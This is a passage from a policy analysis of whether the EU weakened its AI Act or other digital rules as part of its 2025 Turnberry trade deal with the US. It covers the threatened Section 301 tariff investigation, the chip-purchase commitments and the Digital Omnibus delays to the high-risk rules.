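Trump went further on 24 July, announcing that the US would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" (Reuters, *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*). He also said that the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Only the Commission or the EU courts can cancel an EU fine, though a tariff could put pressure on the Commission to try.

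### Was the Section 301 investigation opened?

A post on social media does not open a Section 301 case, and USTR can impose tariffs only after it gives notice, invites comments and holds a hearing if anyone asks for one. According to TrendForce, USTR had taken no formal step by 27 July. In August, Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) still said only that USTR "may initiate" the case. No notice of a formal opening was known by early December 2026.

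Other accounts suggested that Section 301 action was already under way. ITIF, which supports retaliation against the DMA, welcomed the announcement in *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) as if the administration were already starting the case. Steptoe wrote in June that European digital services taxes were under Section 301 investigation, but Covington's August survey of pending cases lists none on those taxes.

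The EU does face other Section 301 cases, which are easy to confuse with the one Trump announced.

| Subject | Start | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Excess manufacturing capacity | 11 March 2026 | USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods in November 2026; comments are due by 5 January 2027 |
| Imports made with forced labour | 12 March 2026 | A 10% tariff on EU goods took effect on 24 July 2026 |
| German drug prices | 18 June 2026 | USTR scheduled a hearing for 22 September 2026 |
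| EU fines on American technology companies | Trump announced it on 24 July 2026 | No formal opening known by early December 2026 |

The excess-capacity and forced-labour cases stem from a US Supreme Court ruling in early 2026 that Trump's emergency tariffs were unlawful. The ruling removed the legal basis for many of the tariffs in his trade deals. The administration imposed a temporary 10% tariff on imports from February to July and used the time to prepare Section 301 cases. According to Covington, officials presented the two cases as a way to rebuild the earlier tariffs.

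In November USTR concluded that the manufacturing practices of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened US commerce (USTR, 2026). *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (Financial News, 2026) reported the rates and the deadline for comments. The Commission had denied exporting excess capacity when the case began (Corlin, 2026, *Commission denies unfair trade practices as US opens new probe*). In November it rejected the accusation again and told Washington to respect the 15% ceiling (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*).

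The legal basis for the proposed tariff is manufacturing, and its rate is the one in the Turnberry deal, so it is not a penalty for the Google fine. USTR had suggested over the summer that the excess-capacity and forced-labour tariffs together would stay within the ceilings of existing deals. A digital case could add another tariff, which could apply to goods unrelated to technology.

Brazil's case shows that the threat is credible. USTR opened an investigation in July 2025 that covered Brazilian policy on digital trade and electronic payments, among other complaints, and a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods took effect a year later. USTR can also move faster, as it did in the forced-labour case, where it reached its findings in 82 days. At that pace, an investigation opened on the day of Trump's announcement would have produced findings by mid-October. The administration may be holding the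 case back as leverage in the talks, or it may simply have prioritized rebuilding its general tariffs.

### Why is Washington still complaining?

In his July statement on the Google fine, Greer complained about its effect on trade relations but identified no commitment that the Commission had violated. If the EU had promised softer enforcement in 2025, the obvious American response would have been to accuse it of breaking that promise.

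US officials cite specific commitments when they have them. In August 2026 they urged the EU to ease its supply chain laws for companies, arguing that it had pledged not to let such laws restrict trade, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). In testimony that appears in *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), Greer pointed to a document in which South Korea "specifically agreed and committed" not to use digital rules in a discriminatory way. The Joint Statement with the EU contains no such commitment, despite Greer's December 2025 claim.

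Nobody has produced evidence of a secret EU promise, and Greer's remark in April 2026 counts against one. If the US and the Commission were then discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", they can hardly have struck a bargain over it nine months earlier. Continued US complaints do not completely rule out a promise, however. The EU could have made one and then broken it, which would fit Greer's disappointment in December, or Washington could have obtained something and wanted more.

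## Was the AI Act part of the bargain?

The Joint Statement's main commitments on AI, in point 5, concern hardware. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States" to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The South China Morning Post noted that this phrase is often a euphemism for China.

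### Chips and technology security

Such requirements control who may hold advanced chips and where. Trade commissioner Šefčovič said on 21 August 2025 that the Americans wanted the chips to stay in Europe and not be "transshipped somewhere else". Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reports him saying this would be "nothing new" for European companies.

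Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert, thought the clause could mean much more. In CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, he suggested that Washington might approve individual data centres, inspect them and require operators to keep the chips at authorised sites. He compared this to a Biden-era rule, since rescinded, that limited some EU countries' access to leading chips.

The European Commission soon described the pledge more narrowly, writing in its *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement* that the EU "only commits to work closely with the US" to keep AI chips away from untrustworthy parties. In point 5, by contrast, the EU plans to bring its requirements into line with American ones.

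The Joint Statement sets no deadline for the chip purchases, but they are behind the pace needed to finish by the end of 2028, which is about $1 billion a month from September 2025. Evenett (2026), in *One Year Since Turnberry*, found that EU imports of integrated circuits from the US averaged only about $0.36 billion a month up to May 2026, and many of those were not AI chips. The import figures leave out American-designed chips shipped directly from factories in Asia.

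Funding is another obstacle. The most likely large buyers are the planned AI "gigafactories", computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. On 30 July 2026, the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, at a total cost of about €30 billion. Firm commitments came to only about €1 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026).

The most visible follow-up on security is Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals. The Commission signed its declaration for the EU in June 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reported that the Commission had assured governments that the declaration was not legally binding and left the EU's regulatory autonomy intact. The Commission also said it was joining on the understanding that the Joint Statement guaranteed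 Europe's access to advanced chips. But in point 5 of that statement, the US promises only to "endeavour to facilitate" exports once the security requirements are in place.

None of this changes the AI Act, which does not regulate who may buy chips or where they may be resold. A developer has the same duties under the Act whichever chips it uses.

Chips could still give Washington leverage over the AI Act. Four days after the Joint Statement came out, Trump threatened to limit chip exports to countries with digital rules. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, warned that the US could tie access to restricted technology to purchases of other American products. The US could also offer concessions on other issues to countries that buy American AI. A demand to change the AI Act in return for chips would go beyond anything in point 5.

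### Did the Commission say the AI Act was off the table?

Before the deal, Virkkunen told Politico that the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA were outside the trade talks. The interview probably dates from 1 July 2025, because the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal* places her remarks on a Tuesday, two days before a meeting between Šefčovič and Greer.

In its August Q&A denial, the Commission named only the DMA and the DSA. The AI Act's omission is weak evidence of a concession, because the question was about those two laws and the answer also covered digital regulation in general. The Commission had also been consulting on changes to the AI Act since April, so it could hardly promise not to change it.

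Brussels Signal's *Addressing DMA and DSA issues would aid EU and US* noted in August 2025 that American officials might later use the phrase "unjustified digital trade barriers" against the AI Act. *All the trade promises* (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026) listed easing "green and tech regulations" among the promises that Trump and von der Leyen had made at Turnberry. The Joint Statement contains promises on green rules, but its only specific promise on tech regulation is that the EU will not introduce network usage fees.

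### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

On 19 November 2025, less than four months after the Turnberry deal, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. Critics connect this proposal with the deal.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment, education or policing, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. The rules require companies that provide such systems to meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

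| Rule | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, for example medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

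The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to apply some time after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case of further delay. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted that position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the governments gave final approval on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

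Some other changes reduce companies' obligations. Companies must now support the development of their staff's AI skills, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level. AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as a safety component. Machinery has moved out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime, though the Commission can add AI requirements through the EU law on machinery. Mid-sized companies get some of the relief that smaller ones already had.

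But most of the AI Act's duties remain. The high-risk requirements start later, and White & Case told businesses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". Most transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026. The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them or the Commission's power to fine those companies.

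The Omnibus also gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises many AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Large American companies may find one regulator easier to deal with than 27, but the change also puts more of their AI under direct Commission supervision, so it's hard to see it as a simple favour to them.

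### The evidence of American pressure

The most direct evidence is a Financial Times report of 7 November 2025, which also ran in The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). An unnamed senior official in Brussels said the EU had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to the AI Act and other EU digital laws. The Financial Times also reported that EU officials were wary of provoking the White House to retaliate.

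This suggests that Brussels did not keep Washington out of the discussion. But "engaging" could mean anything from listening to complaints to negotiating over particular articles, and the official did not say what the Americans asked for or whether they got it. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) repeated the claim from the same report, so it is not a second confirmation.

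Concern about American influence began before the deal. In March 2025, several MEPs wrote to Virkkunen about a draft code of practice for makers of general-purpose models. They complained that it presented mandatory duties, such as testing models for discrimination and disinformation risks, as "entirely voluntary". They also worried that the Commission might be trying to please Trump, Fortune (2025) reported.

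The American draft trade agreement of June 2025 reportedly also included objections to the AI Act. The US government plainly wanted a weaker law, but the evidence does not link any particular American request to a particular change in the Omnibus.

### The reasons the Commission gave

The European Commission's proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), blamed the delay on late preparations. The technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. These standards translate broad legal duties, such as making a system robust, into specifications that a company can follow. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that enforce the law and the bodies that check certain products before sale.

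Parliament and the governments repeated this explanation in the final text of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It is credible because many of the standards and guidelines were still in development after the law took effect, according to White & Case. The original dates would have required companies to comply before they had the tools to show that they did.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but they don't explain why the Omnibus also relaxes staff training requirements and treats machinery differently. The Commission and lawmakers justified those changes more by citing compliance costs, overlap with other laws and competitiveness. The Commission estimated that its proposal could save businesses and public authorities between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical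 in nature".

European businesses also wanted relief from EU digital rules. In autumn 2025, the Commission received 513 responses to a call for evidence on simplifying digital law, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate survey. The Commission reported broad support for simpler application of some digital rules, but less agreement on specific measures. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) listed European technology groups alongside American companies and the Trump administration as sources of pressure.

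Semafor also cited a survey in which nearly 60% of small European technology businesses said regulation had delayed them. The survey came from The App Association, the American industry group that had complained that the Joint Statement included no action on the AI Act. The survey may describe real problems, but it is not independent evidence of a purely European demand.

### Which causes came before Turnberry?

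The Commission began its simplification project before the Turnberry deal. It announced its wider programme to cut regulation in early 2025, and on 9 April, more than three months before the deal, it began consulting on "possible simplification" of the AI Act. Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* reported that the European Consumer Organisation objected at once, because the Commission was considering cuts before much of the law applied. The Commission also discussed the planned digital simplification package with national governments in June.

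The deal Trump and von der Leyen struck at Turnberry therefore cannot have started the project, but American pressure also predates the deal. The April consultation opened a week after Trump declared his trade emergency, and MEPs had already voiced their suspicions in March. The Commission formally proposed postponing the high-risk rules only after the deal, so it could have changed the proposal's content in response to Washington.

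### Concession or domestic reform?

Critics who see a concession have a reasonable case. Washington objected to the AI Act, threatened tariffs over digital rules and talked to Brussels about changing the law. Within a year of the deal, the EU had delayed some of the Act's most demanding provisions. Its existing simplification programme would have given it good cover for calming Washington without admitting it. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported criticism that Europe was "caving in to Big Tech", though giving in to companies is a different charge from keeping a promise to Trump.

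Defenders can answer that the delay solved a real problem and applies to companies of every nationality. The Omnibus also left in place the duties on makers of general-purpose models, many of whom are American. Those duties would have been an obvious first thing to relax if the aim had been to satisfy the US government.

Lawmakers also reduced some of the proposed relief for companies. The draft that the Financial Times saw would have delayed fines under the transparency rules until August 2027. The Commission's formal proposal instead gave companies six extra months to mark the output of existing generative AI systems, and lawmakers moved that deadline forward to December 2026. They also kept companies' duty to support AI skills, which the Commission had wanted to shift to itself and national governments.

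Votes in Parliament also show that support for simplifying the AI Act extended beyond supporters of the Turnberry deal. In March 2026, 569 MEPs backed the changes to the AI Act, but only 440 voted in June for the main tariff law carrying out the deal. Well over 100 MEPs who backed the AI changes therefore did not vote for the tariff law, though their reasons varied.

Washington does not seem to have treated the Omnibus as a trade concession either. Five days after the Commission proposed it, Lutnick was still asking the EU to reconsider its digital rules in return for lower metal tariffs.

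Domestic causes explain most of the Omnibus better than a trade bargain does, and the late standards are enough to explain the main delay. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act or affected some details, but the public evidence does not show which details.

Records of the Commission's talks with American officials could help show whether the AI Act was part of the bargain. A request from Washington followed by a matching change in the next draft would support the critics, especially if no European company or government had asked for it. So would a message in which either side described the Omnibus as a way to honour the Turnberry deal. Drafts from before July 2025 that already contained the same delays would support the Commission. If the Commission proposes another postponement before December 2027 even though the standards are ready, it will no longer be able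 to use its main explanation for the first one.
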